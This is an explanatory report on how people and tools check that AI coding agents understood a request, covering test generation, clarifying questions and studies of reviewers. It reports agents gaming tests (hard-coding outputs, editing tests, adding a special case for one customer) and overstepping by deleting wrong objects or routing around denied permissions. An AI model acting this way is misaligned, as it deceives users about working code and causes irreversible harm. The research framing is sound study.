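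An agent can work out a test's expected output from the request, or it can run the program and record its output. Suppose the agent writes the query `paid = 0`, runs it on the owner's five customers, and records the result, which is Ada, Dev and Eve. A test with that expected output passes. It will catch later accidental changes to the query's behaviour, but it cannot show that the query wrongly omits Ben, because the expected output came from the query.

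A model that sees the code while writing tests may copy the code's faults into them, as happened with formal contracts. Chu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models that saw incorrect code sometimes wrote tests that accepted the incorrect behaviour.

Filtering can make this worse. Some tools discard any generated test that fails on the current code because they assume the test is wrong. That assumption is usually right. In one comparison that Chu and colleagues report, the best model, a small one by today's standards, exposed 8 of 163 real bugs and produced about 135 failing tests for each one that revealed a bug. But the filter also removes the tests that reveal bugs. The remaining tests all pass on the current code, whether or not that code does what the user wanted.

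Tests written from the request alone avoid copying the code, but the model may still misread the request the same way both times. Only the user can settle what the output should be, and won't answer many questions, so the agent has to choose a few good ones.

### TiCoder's questions

Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, introduced TiCoder, an early tool that chooses such questions. It works like this:

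1. A language model writes a number of candidate programs for the request. It also writes tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and records which programs give the proposed output.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly, shows it to the user and asks whether the proposed output is right.
4. If the user answers "yes", TiCoder discards the programs that give a different output. If the user answers "no", it discards the programs that give the proposed output. If the user answers "undefined", it discards nothing.
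5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it runs out of tests or reaches a limit on questions. The user then gets the remaining programs and the approved tests.

"Undefined" is for inputs the program was never meant to handle, such as −4 for a function that takes square roots of positive numbers. A correct program may do anything with such an input, so TiCoder could discard the right program if it acted on the result.

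Lahiri gives an example in which a user asks for the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder proposes [2,3] for the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], and the user says "yes". It then proposes [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], and the user says "no", because they want each shared number only once. To see what these answers achieve, suppose that the model had written eight programs of four kinds:

| What the program returns | Number of programs | Output for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | Output for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
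|---|---|---|---|
| Each shared number once | 3 | [2,3] | [2] |
| Each shared number as many times as both lists contain it | 2 | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| Everything in the first list that is also in the second | 2 | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| Numbers that are in the same position in both lists | 1 | [] | [2] |

If p programs give the proposed output and f programs give another, the test's score is

min(p, f) / max(p, f).

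The test that proposes [2,3] splits the programs seven to one, so it scores 1/7. The test that proposes [2,2] splits them four to four and scores 1, so TiCoder would ask about it first. Either answer leaves four programs. If the user says "no", the question about [2,3] then removes the program that compares positions, and the remaining three all do the same thing.

A question that splits the candidate programs evenly halves their number whatever the user answers, so three such questions reduce eight programs to one, and seven are enough to reduce 100 to one. If a question splits eight programs seven to one, the user's answer will probably remove only one. If each of the eight is equally likely to be right, the average number left is (7/8) × 7 + (1/8) × 1 = 6.25, compared with 4 for an even split.

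A "no" to [2,2] doesn't show that any of the remaining programs is right. Someone who wanted only the numbers that occur exactly once in each list would also reject [2,2], because they expect an empty list. None of the eight programs implements that reading, so TiCoder would end up with three wrong programs. It would be safer to finish by showing the user [2], the output of the remaining programs, and asking whether it is correct.

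Asking the user about a test sometimes doesn't eliminate any candidate programs. For one programming problem, the highest-scoring test had 0 as the proposed output for an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 returned 0, 11 returned something else and 61 crashed. TiCoder ignores crashes when scoring tests, so the split looked fairly even, at 8 to 11. But the official solution also crashed on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined" and no program could be discarded.

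### A study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri later calls them all professional developers. Each participant did three short Python tasks. For each task, they saw up to five programs and had to say which, if any, was correct. One program was correct, and the others contained mistakes that GPT-3.5 had made. Participants did one task without TiCoder, one with yes-or-no questions about two tests, and one where they had to supply the expected outputs themselves.

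Participants answered correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with its yes-or-no questions. When they had to supply the outputs, they answered correctly 64% of the time, which was not significantly different from working without TiCoder. Answering the questions did not lengthen the tasks overall, and participants found the work less demanding.

One task was to find the smallest non-negative integer missing from a sorted list. For [1,2,4,6], the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Recognising a right answer was evidently easier than producing one, though Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. Either mistake would make TiCoder discard every correct program.

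The study was small and used textbook exercises. The researchers had also chosen tests that they knew would expose one or two of the wrong programs, so participants who answered correctly had only three or four programs left to choose from. All participants could read and run Python. Many people who can't would still understand the questions about outputs, but the study did not measure how well they would do.

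A larger simulation used each problem's official solution, instead of a person, to answer the questions. With yes-or-no answers, GPT-4's success rate on one set of problems rose from 67% to 82% after one question, and to 84% after five. Most of the gain came from the first question, which is encouraging for users who do not want to answer many. However, current models would start from a much higher success rate, and real users make mistakes that the official solution does not.

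### When all the candidates agree

TiCoder can present a choice to the user only if the candidate programs differ on it, and, as with voting, they may all share one reading. *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) examined how often this happens. The researchers took 49 programming problems, removed some requirements from each, and turned them into hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five programs per problem from the shortened request and one visible test.

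More than 92% of the programs passed the visible test. On the average problem, 54.5% of Claude's passing programs and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's failed a hidden test. For over 90% of the problems, either all of a model's passing programs failed the hidden test or none did. One request was to return the unique elements of a list, and the hidden requirement was to sort them. The visible test used the list [-2,4,4,6,6], which is already sorted. Every program that passed it failed the hidden test, which used an unsorted list and expected [-2,0,3,5].

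The failure rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary requests, because some of the hidden requirements were impossible to guess. In one problem, the program was supposed to swap upper and lower case but reverse the text if it contained no letters. The agreement between programs is more worrying, because generating more programs with the same model would rarely have produced one that followed the other reading, leaving no disagreement to ask the user about. Lahiri notes that sampling also gets expensive when the request is for a large piece of software instead of a single function.

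### Clarifying questions

An agent can also ask the user about the request itself. In ClarifyGPT, a system from 2023, a model wrote several programs for the same request. If the programs gave different results, the model took this as a sign that the request was ambiguous and asked the user a question in ordinary language. According to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), this raised GPT-4's score on one set of problems from 71% to 81%.

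Models' clarifying questions do not always cover what is missing from a request. For *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two annotators deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming-contest tasks. A model could write the program or ask one question at a time, and it received a missing detail if it asked about it. The tasks needed an average of 1.65 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29, GPT-5 averaged 0.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.22, but many of Gemini's questions were not about the missing details. When two details were missing, the best model asked about both in only 8% of tasks. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the tasks with the full text but 41.1% when it had to ask for the missing details.

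Sometimes the missing detail was an example. One task was to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given word, and the annotators deleted the example in which ABC becomes ABCBA. The model did not ask about the missing example. It added the whole word in reverse, which gives ABCCBA, a palindrome but not the shortest one.

The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so today's may do better. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (Le, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that asks questions while the user is still writing. If someone describes an online shop's checkout without mentioning failed payments, the assistant asks how to handle them. Le and colleagues tested it on 100 software tasks with 353 gaps, ambiguities and contradictions, using language models in place of human writers. These simulated writers dealt with 4.5 to 13.0 percentage points more of the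 problems than when the questions came only at the end. The assistant was better at reminding them of things they had left out than at getting them to fix ambiguous wording. The experiment cannot show whether real people would tolerate the interruptions.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions. Suppose Alice wants to blur every face except her own in her photos and edits one photo as an example. In that photo, she is also the only person smiling, the only blonde and the person furthest to the left, so four different programs fit. Socrates describes an imaginary photo of Alice and two other people and asks her which faces should stay clear. Each of the four programs would leave a different set of faces clear, so her answer shows which program she wants.

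The options must not overlap, and every candidate program has to match one of them. If the largest group of programs behind any option has m of the N candidates, then whatever the user answers, the tool can discard at least

1 − m/N

of them. With 12 programs in four equal groups, that is 75%, compared with 50% for an even yes-or-no question.

In one study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to supply the output for an example. People in the TiCoder results also did worse when they had to supply outputs. In a separate experiment where every answer was correct, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 tasks. Older tools that asked for outputs found it in about 76% to 86% of the tasks, depending on the tool and the kind of task. Most of their failures happened because they stopped once the remaining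 programs agreed on a fixed set of inputs, even though those programs still differed on other inputs.

Those 157 successes required the intended program to be among the initial candidates, and DevIntent suggests it often isn't. Socrates also uses a language model to translate its logical questions into English, and nothing checks that translation. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk negligible because the questions use a small, fixed vocabulary. The risk would be larger for a request with terms like "has not paid".

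### Listing the agent's decisions

Asking about every choice before starting would be slow, so some tools list choices for the user to review and change. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, a code editor extension whose agent turns choices it might otherwise make silently into yes-or-no questions, with an argument for each answer. For a website that manages conference papers, it might ask, "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The programmer's answers go into a list, and the agent writes a set of tests for each answer. Aporia shows five questions at a time because more overwhelmed people in early trials.

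Fourteen programmers added one feature to such a website with Aporia and another with Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. Claude Code mostly presented its choices in a written plan. Afterwards, the programmers described what their program did without looking at the code. With Aporia, 4.7% of their statements contradicted the program, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. For example, one participant believed that unrelated users could see nothing, but anyone could open the papers.

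Participants rated the list of decisions 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the tests 3.3, and 11 of the 14 said they did not always engage with the tests. Each test came with a one-line summary of its input and output, but many participants overlooked the summaries too. This casts doubt on the idea that users will check an agent's reading of a request through tests. TiCoder shows the user one test and waits for an answer, whereas a file full of tests is easy to ignore, even for a programmer.

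A list also has weaknesses. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The list also omits any assumption the agent does not notice, which Kasibatla and colleagues regard as an open problem.

### Rules that cover many inputs

Each example covers a single input. In property-based testing, the user or agent states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program checks it on many randomly generated inputs. Koen Claessen and John Hughes made the method popular with QuickCheck, a tool they presented in 2000.

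"Remove duplicates" could mean turning [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4] or into [1,3,4]. The rule "No number appears twice in the result" holds for both results, while "Every number in the original list appears in the result" holds only for [1,2,3,4]. Someone who cannot read code can understand both rules, but only the second would show them which reading the agent chose.

Metamorphic testing compares two runs of the program. The user does not need to know the right output for either run, only how the output should change when the input changes. This helps when the full output is too large to check. If the firm had 5,000 customers, the owner could not easily confirm that a list of 600 names was right, but she could say that a £1 payment should not remove a customer who still owes £99. A program can add a £1 payment to Ada's record and run the query again. The test fails if the query looks for `paid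 = 0`, because Ada is no longer on the list, and passes if it looks for `paid < amount`.

The owner could also say that a bank transfer nobody can match to a customer should not change who gets a reminder. Testing that rule would have exposed the faulty query, which returned an empty list after a clerk left a customer number blank. But a query that always returns an empty list would satisfy both rules, because no name disappears from it, so the owner also needs at least one ordinary example of a customer who should be on the list, such as Ada.

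### A thousand tests without a failure

Random tests can miss a difference that a single well-chosen example would show. Suppose a program tests the second rule for "remove duplicates" on random lists of five numbers between 1 and 100,000. The two readings differ only when a list contains a repeat. Five numbers form ten pairs, and the numbers in each pair match with a probability of 1 in 100,000, so about one list in 10,000 contains a repeat. The probability that at least one of 1,000 lists does is

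1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

More than nine times out of ten, the program with the wrong reading would therefore pass all 1,000 tests.

The same reasoning shows how much a run of successful tests can establish. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n random tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

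3/n.

With 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.3%, or 30 failures per 10,000 inputs. Lowering it to 1 per 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests.

The bound holds only if the test inputs resemble the inputs the program will get in use. People usually ask to remove duplicates from lists that contain some, so a program built on the wrong reading could fail on one random list in 10,000 but on nearly every list the user has. Drawing the five numbers from 1 to 10 instead would give a repeat in about 70% of the lists, and the test would fail almost at once. The bound also assumes that the rule or expected output is right. If the tests came from the program's own behaviour, a million of them could pass even if the program doesn't do what the user wanted.

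### When the agent can see the tests

An agent can revise its program to pass every test the user has approved without learning the general rule. After the owner says Ben should get the email, the agent could add `OR name = 'Ben'` to its query. The test would pass, but the query would still miss every other customer who has paid part of a bill.

Haing and colleagues cite studies in which models wrote the expected outputs directly into the program, edited the tests or removed the failing feature. How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model now. In the tests behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the best model cheated in under 1% of runs and the worst in more than half. These rates cover cheating on tasks in general, so they do not measure how often an agent would cheat on tests a user had approved.

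In TiCoder, the model writes all the candidate programs before the user answers any questions, so it cannot tailor them to the answers. A coding agent that keeps revising its work can, but withholding some of the user's answers from it partly prevents this. If the agent has been given only the test about Ben, testing its code on a second part-paid customer in a copy of the records will expose a special case written just for him.

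## What people can judge when shown code, assertions or explanations

The owner of the small firm only has to think about one customer to decide whether Ben should get an email. Agents often ask users to judge something harder, such as a rule that should hold for every customer, an explanation of a method or the code itself. The user then approves it or asks for changes. Approval is useful evidence only if people approve right answers much more often than wrong ones.

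### An assertion that nearly everyone accepted

An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. Reviewing a few assertions takes much less reading than reviewing a whole program. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, could judge assertions. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description of its purpose and an assertion about its output that an older GPT model had written. They had to assume that the function worked and decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

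The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same as chance. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect assertion was:

```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
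```

Here `l1` and `l2` are the two lists, and `ret` is the function's result. For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the correct result is [1]. The assertion compares `ret` with a list of every value in `l1` that is also in `l2` and occurs exactly once in `ret`. When `ret` is [1], that list is [1,1], because 1 is in `l1` twice, so the assertion rejects the correct result. It would also reject [1,1], because 1 would then occur twice in `ret`. For these two lists, it accepts only an empty result. Just 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong.

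Kaufman and colleagues called an assertion incorrect if it rejected some right result, so their main measure shows how well people notice assertions that are too strict. A "correct" assertion could still be too loose. The one for this function was:

```
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret)
    and ret == sorted(set(ret))
```

The assertion requires every number in the result to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted without repeats. An empty list always passes, as it did with the contract GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for a similar task. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion described its function. For correct assertions, these ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with a measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that programmers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but a correlation this weak is little help in judging a single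 assertion.

The results varied a lot between functions. The table shows the three functions where the two percentages differ most and the two where they differ least. Each percentage comes from only about a dozen programmers.

| What the function does | Accepted the correct assertion | Rejected the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the numbers that two lists share | 92% | 10% |
| Checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given distance | 77% | 18% |
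| Checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that all brackets match | 18% | 82% |
| Checks whether three numbers are whole and one is the sum of the other two | 82% | 75% |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 61% | 60% |

Most programmers rejected both assertions for the brackets, so people do not accept everything they see. Overall, though, their approval added little information. If 200 of 1,000 assertions were incorrect and programmers judged them as they did in the experiment, they would approve about 591 of the 800 correct assertions and 102 of the 200 incorrect ones. About 15% of the approved assertions would then be incorrect, compared with 20% of all 1,000. The programmers had almost the same accuracy as the people in Ki and colleagues' experiment who judged Spanish translations without help, despite knowing little or no Spanish.

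Comments in English did not improve accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly. An accurate comment describes what the assertion does, but the reader still has to work out what happens when the first list contains a repeat. Programmers who saw comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions, such as the ban on repeats, were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who saw no comment. That difference may have been due to chance, but programmers were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones. They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99.

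### How programmers looked for mistakes

To find out how people reach these judgements, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. All the assertions had accurate comments. The developers used five strategies, often several at once:

- comparing each condition in the assertion with the function or its description
- following the data through the assertion step by step
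- trying an example that the assertion should accept, and seeing that it does
- looking for an example on which the assertion fails
- relying on intuition

Comparing conditions works well when the assertion omits one. For the function that checks three numbers, a developer noticed that the assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion". It is less useful to compare conditions for the assertion about shared numbers, where nothing seems to be missing. That assertion includes both lists and the sorting, and `ret.count(value) == 1` seems to forbid repeats. The mistake appears only when someone tries a list with a repeated number.

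Developers rarely looked for such an example unless they already had doubts. They decided that the assertion was wrong in 29 of the 50 judgements, and in 18 of those they used an example on which it failed. In 14 of the 18, the example confirmed a suspicion they had formed in some other way. They relied partly on intuition in 12 judgements, and seven of these were mistaken, compared with four of the other 38. Intuition may not have caused the mistakes, since people may fall back on it when an assertion is hard to understand.

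In the main experiment, programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on an incorrect assertion when they rejected it and 97 seconds when they accepted it, which fits this account. A computer can try thousands of examples in that time, whether or not the programmer suspects a mistake. It could then show the programmer that the assertion rejects [1] for the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], and ask whether that is intended.

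### Formulas, and the same formulas in English

Logical formulas seem to be at least as hard to judge as assertions. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, with and without experience of formal methods, to judge specifications for robots playing capture the flag. The robots had to bring the flag home without running into an opponent. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

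On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants judged most valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Suppose a specification requires a robot to fetch the flag but does not require it to avoid opponents. People can easily imagine a winning plan that meets this specification, but a plan that runs into an opponent on the way back may also meet it.

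For each question, a participant saw a formula, an English version with one condition per line, or a decision tree, and the format changed from question to question. Participants preferred the English, but it did not make them significantly more accurate, so the symbols were not the only difficulty. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 who knew them best were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

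Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described temporal logic specifications, the kind used in the experiment, as easy for people to interpret. None of the papers had tested this on anyone but their own authors. Some evidence suggests that trained people can read formal notation. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students on a specification course recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time. Recognising a symbol is much easier than working out everything a specification allows.

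### What business users missed in accurate explanations

Most people who cannot read code will see an explanation instead. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied how well marketing and sales professionals could find flaws in data analyses using only an explanation of the method and its results. Llama 3.1, an older open model, wrote the code and the explanations. The researchers corrected the explanations where necessary so that they described the code accurately, completely and in accessible language. Participants therefore had a nearly perfect back-translation of the code.

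In the first survey, ten people each examined eight analyses of a television company's sales, all with at least one flaw. They saw a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. All ten also had to restate each method in their own words, so that they could not skip the explanation.

Participants found a variety of real flaws, including technical ones, but they did not reliably find any particular flaw. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and every participant missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed.

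Participants found omissions especially hard to notice. Most did not object when the AI left out holidays while trying to explain sudden peaks in sales, although marketing professionals know that holidays affect sales. No participant named any of the factors missing from a model for predicting sales, such as the delayed effects of advertising. To notice a missing step, readers have to think of it themselves instead of comparing a stated step with what they know.

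Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 new participants. They broke every explanation into clearly separated steps, and for half of the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tested just one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. The groups were so small that chance could explain this difference, but the alternatives may also have distracted people from an obvious flaw.

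In four other tasks, people found the most flaws when they saw alternatives, though those flaws were not directly related to the alternatives. Seeing the lists of alternatives may have encouraged them to think more critically in general. Many alternatives were too technical to help directly. For example, one suggested measuring a model's accuracy by its mean absolute error instead of its mean squared error, which would mean little to a sales manager who did not know how the change might affect the company's decisions. Several participants asked for charts and concrete results, including a chief marketing officer who complained that there was "no data or illustration to back up the results".

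### Steps the user could have typed

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a way of explaining code called grounded abstraction matching. Its spreadsheet tool translates generated code into English instructions that the user could have typed to get the same code. The user can correct these instructions and send them back.

In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts with their total hours in space and a list of their missions. She asks the tool to "calculate average mission length". It then works like this:

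1. A language model writes a Python program for the request, and the tool runs it. The user sees the result but not the program.
2. A separate program with fixed rules analyses the code and turns it into numbered steps. Here, the main step is to divide the hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions.
3. The user reads the steps and edits any that are wrong.
4. The tool combines the edited steps into a new request for the language model.

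STS is the code for space shuttle flights, so the program counts only those flights. Astronauts who never flew on the shuttle get an empty cell, which makes the journalist suspicious. The mistake is harder to see in the result for Joseph Acaba, who spent 3,307 hours in space on one shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission. The program divides his hours by 1 instead of 2, which doubles his average, but the result looks ordinary. The journalist can find the cause of both errors in the step about "STS" and replace that step with an instruction to count the commas in the list and add 1.

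Fixed rules produce the steps, so the steps are less likely than a language model's description to present faulty code as what the user wanted. But the rules cover only part of Python, and the wording has to suit both the user and the model. For instance, Python counts positions in a list from 0, so the tool adds 1 before showing a position to the user and subtracts it afterwards. In tests, sending the steps back unchanged gave the same output about 85% of the time. In the other 15% or so, a user could approve a correct description and get a different result by submitting it again.

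Liu and colleagues tested the tool on 24 people, most of whom had some programming experience. Half saw the steps, and the other half got general advice, such as breaking the task down and specifying the kind of output they wanted. Everyone completed all three tasks, and the steps did not significantly reduce the time or number of requests participants needed.

The steps did help people see what had gone wrong. One task was to count how often New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, the American football championship, but the model sometimes counted games played in New Orleans instead. One participant noticed "Host City" in the steps and told the tool to use the "Winner" column. People who saw the steps were also better at recognising that a result was partly right. They built on a partial result in their next request 19 times, compared with seven times in the other group.

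Participants said that the steps made them trust the tool more. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, back-translations also raised people's confidence but did not improve the translations, so greater trust alone is not evidence of better results. The study of the steps did not measure how often people accepted a wrong answer. Its tables had only about 25 rows, so participants could check results by eye, and everyone in both groups eventually succeeded.

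These results are more encouraging than those for the business users, but the tasks were easier. The spreadsheet users had an exact goal, a few short steps and a visible result. The business users had to judge whether a whole method was suitable, and what they missed was often absent from the text. The programmers who saw comments on assertions could already read the assertions, so the comments gave them little new information. A description is probably most useful when it replaces something the reader cannot read and helps them find a detail they can recognise as wrong.

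### Who checks, and how much

More experienced developers report checking generated code more carefully. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding assistants, mostly software developers. Among those with up to seven years' programming experience, 10% to 13% said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. The share was 50% among those with eight to 15 years' experience and 53% among those with more.

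Nearly everyone in the survey had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. People who read more carefully reported this less often, with a correlation of −0.53. The answers are self-reported, and people who think of themselves as careful may also remember fewer mistakes. Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers at work. These developers' understanding of the finished code depended less on seniority than on whether they had written it themselves or it followed their team's conventions.

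People with little experience seem to know about the risks too. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who all create software by describing what they want. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality and generally agreed that it could look right but hide deeper problems. They differed in what they did about it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check generated code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on finding a bug because they could not understand the code.

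When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how people used AI tools and how much they programmed without them, the three labels no longer predicted these habits. People who spent more time programming without AI checked generated code more often, whatever their group. Programming without AI is itself a kind of experience, so the result suggests that regular practice matters more than a job title, not that experience is irrelevant.

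Knowledge of computer science also helps people who never see the code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), 100 students created small apps by describing them to an AI, testing the results and asking for changes. App quality correlated with the students' scores on a computer science test (0.39) and with their writing skills (0.29). The link with computer science remained after the researchers took general reasoning ability into account. However, the students could look at samples of the apps they had to make, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. The scores also do not show whether better students noticed more mistakes or caused fewer by writing better requests.

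In contrast, Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that more experienced programmers judged assertions more accurately. The surveys asked how often people check, while the experiment measured how accurately they judged when required to check. Someone who checks every program will catch more mistakes than someone who checks one in ten, even if both are equally accurate when they check. In addition, most of the programmers in the experiment had between one and ten years' experience, so it may have included too few with longer careers to reveal a difference like the one in Bangladesh.

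### Judging rules or judging cases

Lahiri expects specifications to become the main way people tell machines what they want and check that they get it. His proposal seems to have a serious problem if programmers reject only half of the assertions that are too strict and most people who assess a formula miss the losing plans it allows.

*SpecSyn* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Programmers rated its generated specifications about as highly as reference ones, both for helping them understand a program and for capturing what it was meant to do. But high ratings don't show that the programmers could find faults in the specifications. Programmers in the assertion experiment were also confident about assertions they had misjudged.

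A better defence is that reviewing an assertion badly might still be better than reviewing 500 lines of code badly, or reviewing nothing at all. None of these experiments compared people who reviewed a specification with people who reviewed the code for the same task. An assertion also keeps checking results after someone approves it. If it is too strict, it will eventually reject a correct result and cause an error, which gives people another chance to notice the mistake. They still have to realise that the fault is in the assertion, or they or their agent may "repair" a correct program. If the assertion is too loose, it will accept some wrong results without causing an error, so people get no such warning.

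Lahiri also expects people to need help judging formulas. He calls for explanations in ordinary language, templates and suggestions that indicate how certain the system is, and he points to TiCoder, whose questions more than doubled programmers' accuracy. That result is consistent with the poor performance on assertions, because each TiCoder question is about a single input. To approve an assertion, a programmer has to consider every input, including ones nobody has mentioned, such as lists with repeats.

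Siu and colleagues recommend showing example plans alongside a specification, and asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. The mixed results with business users suggest that how a tool presents the choice matters. The owner of the small firm may see no difference between looking for unpaid invoices and adding up balances. She could choose more easily if the agent named a customer who would get a reminder with one method but not the other.

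## When the translation is an action

The owner of the small firm can replace a bad query after approving it, but she cannot take back an email that a customer has already read. Agents also translate requests into sequences of actions when they buy things, delete files or control robots.

There may be no text to check in advance, because an agent usually chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. When there is text, its effect depends on the state of the world. The command `rm -r backups/old` deletes whatever that folder contains at the time, which may be harmless on a test machine and disastrous on the firm's only server. Some actions also cannot be undone, and stopping halfway is not always safe, since a drone that stops its motors in flight will fall.

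### One request about backups

Suppose the firm's server is nearly full and the owner tells an agent to "clear out the old backups". The server holds nightly copies of the customer records, a copy made in December for the accountant, and a folder called `old-shop-backup` with the only remaining copy of the orders from the firm's previous website.

| Where meaning can slip | What the request leaves open | A possible mistake |
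|---|---|---|
| Reference | Whether "old" describes the backups or the thing they are backups of | Deleting the only record of the old website's orders |
| Scope | Whether the request covers copies made for other people | Deleting the accountant's copy |
| Timing | Whether a newer copy exists and works | Deleting last month's copies just after the new backup has failed |
| Side effects | Whether anything depends on the files | Deleting a full copy that later copies need, because they store only the changes since then |
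| When to stop | Whether the owner wants some free space or wants every old copy gone | Deleting more after there is enough space |

A programmer could explain that `find backups -mtime +30 -delete` deletes files unchanged for more than 30 days, but could not tell from the command that an accountant still needs one of them.

Ordinary permissions don't solve this, since the agent can't do the job without permission to delete backups. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents can respect every permission and still exceed the task. It adds that agents look for another route when a request is denied. That is useful when a download fails, but not when someone has locked a file to keep it.

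### How often agents ask, guess or overreach

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 maintenance tasks of this kind, such as deleting stale branches of a project. Each request came in 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran in isolated containers with approval prompts turned off. A program then compared the state before and after, and checked the changes against a list of what should have changed.

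Across five combinations of model and coding tool, agents did exactly the right thing in 15.5% to 36.8% of runs. In 27.0% to 46.3%, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. They asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. With every combination, agents overstepped in more than half of the runs where they acted.

The agents' accuracy depended most on how precisely the request identified the object. When the request named it exactly, 67.9% of their actions were right, compared with 8.6% when the request was vaguest. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because several objects fitted the vague requests and only one counted as right. The agents could have asked for clarification, but they acted on 36.4% to 81.3% of the vaguest requests.

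Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that agents have an obvious question to ask when the object is unclear, but not when the action is merely dangerous. The coding tool also matters. One OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own tool and in 10.5% with another. The models were small or are now fairly old, so current agents may do better.

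*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent models. It takes 48 tasks and makes the goal, context or constraints ambiguous, or leaves them out. Five models worked with four tools, for 20,160 runs in all. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent received | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
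| No clear goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Key context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The standard in the last row is harsh, because the agents had to obey rules that nobody had told them. But people do leave such rules unsaid, and the result of breaking one looks like success. The owner would see that the server has free space again and might not think about the accountant's copy for months.

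Agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the underspecified runs with three of the four tools, and in 26.6% with the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to these questions would have raised the share of runs that did both by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when the constraints were. Agents tend to stop when the goal is missing, but they can still finish the job without the constraints.

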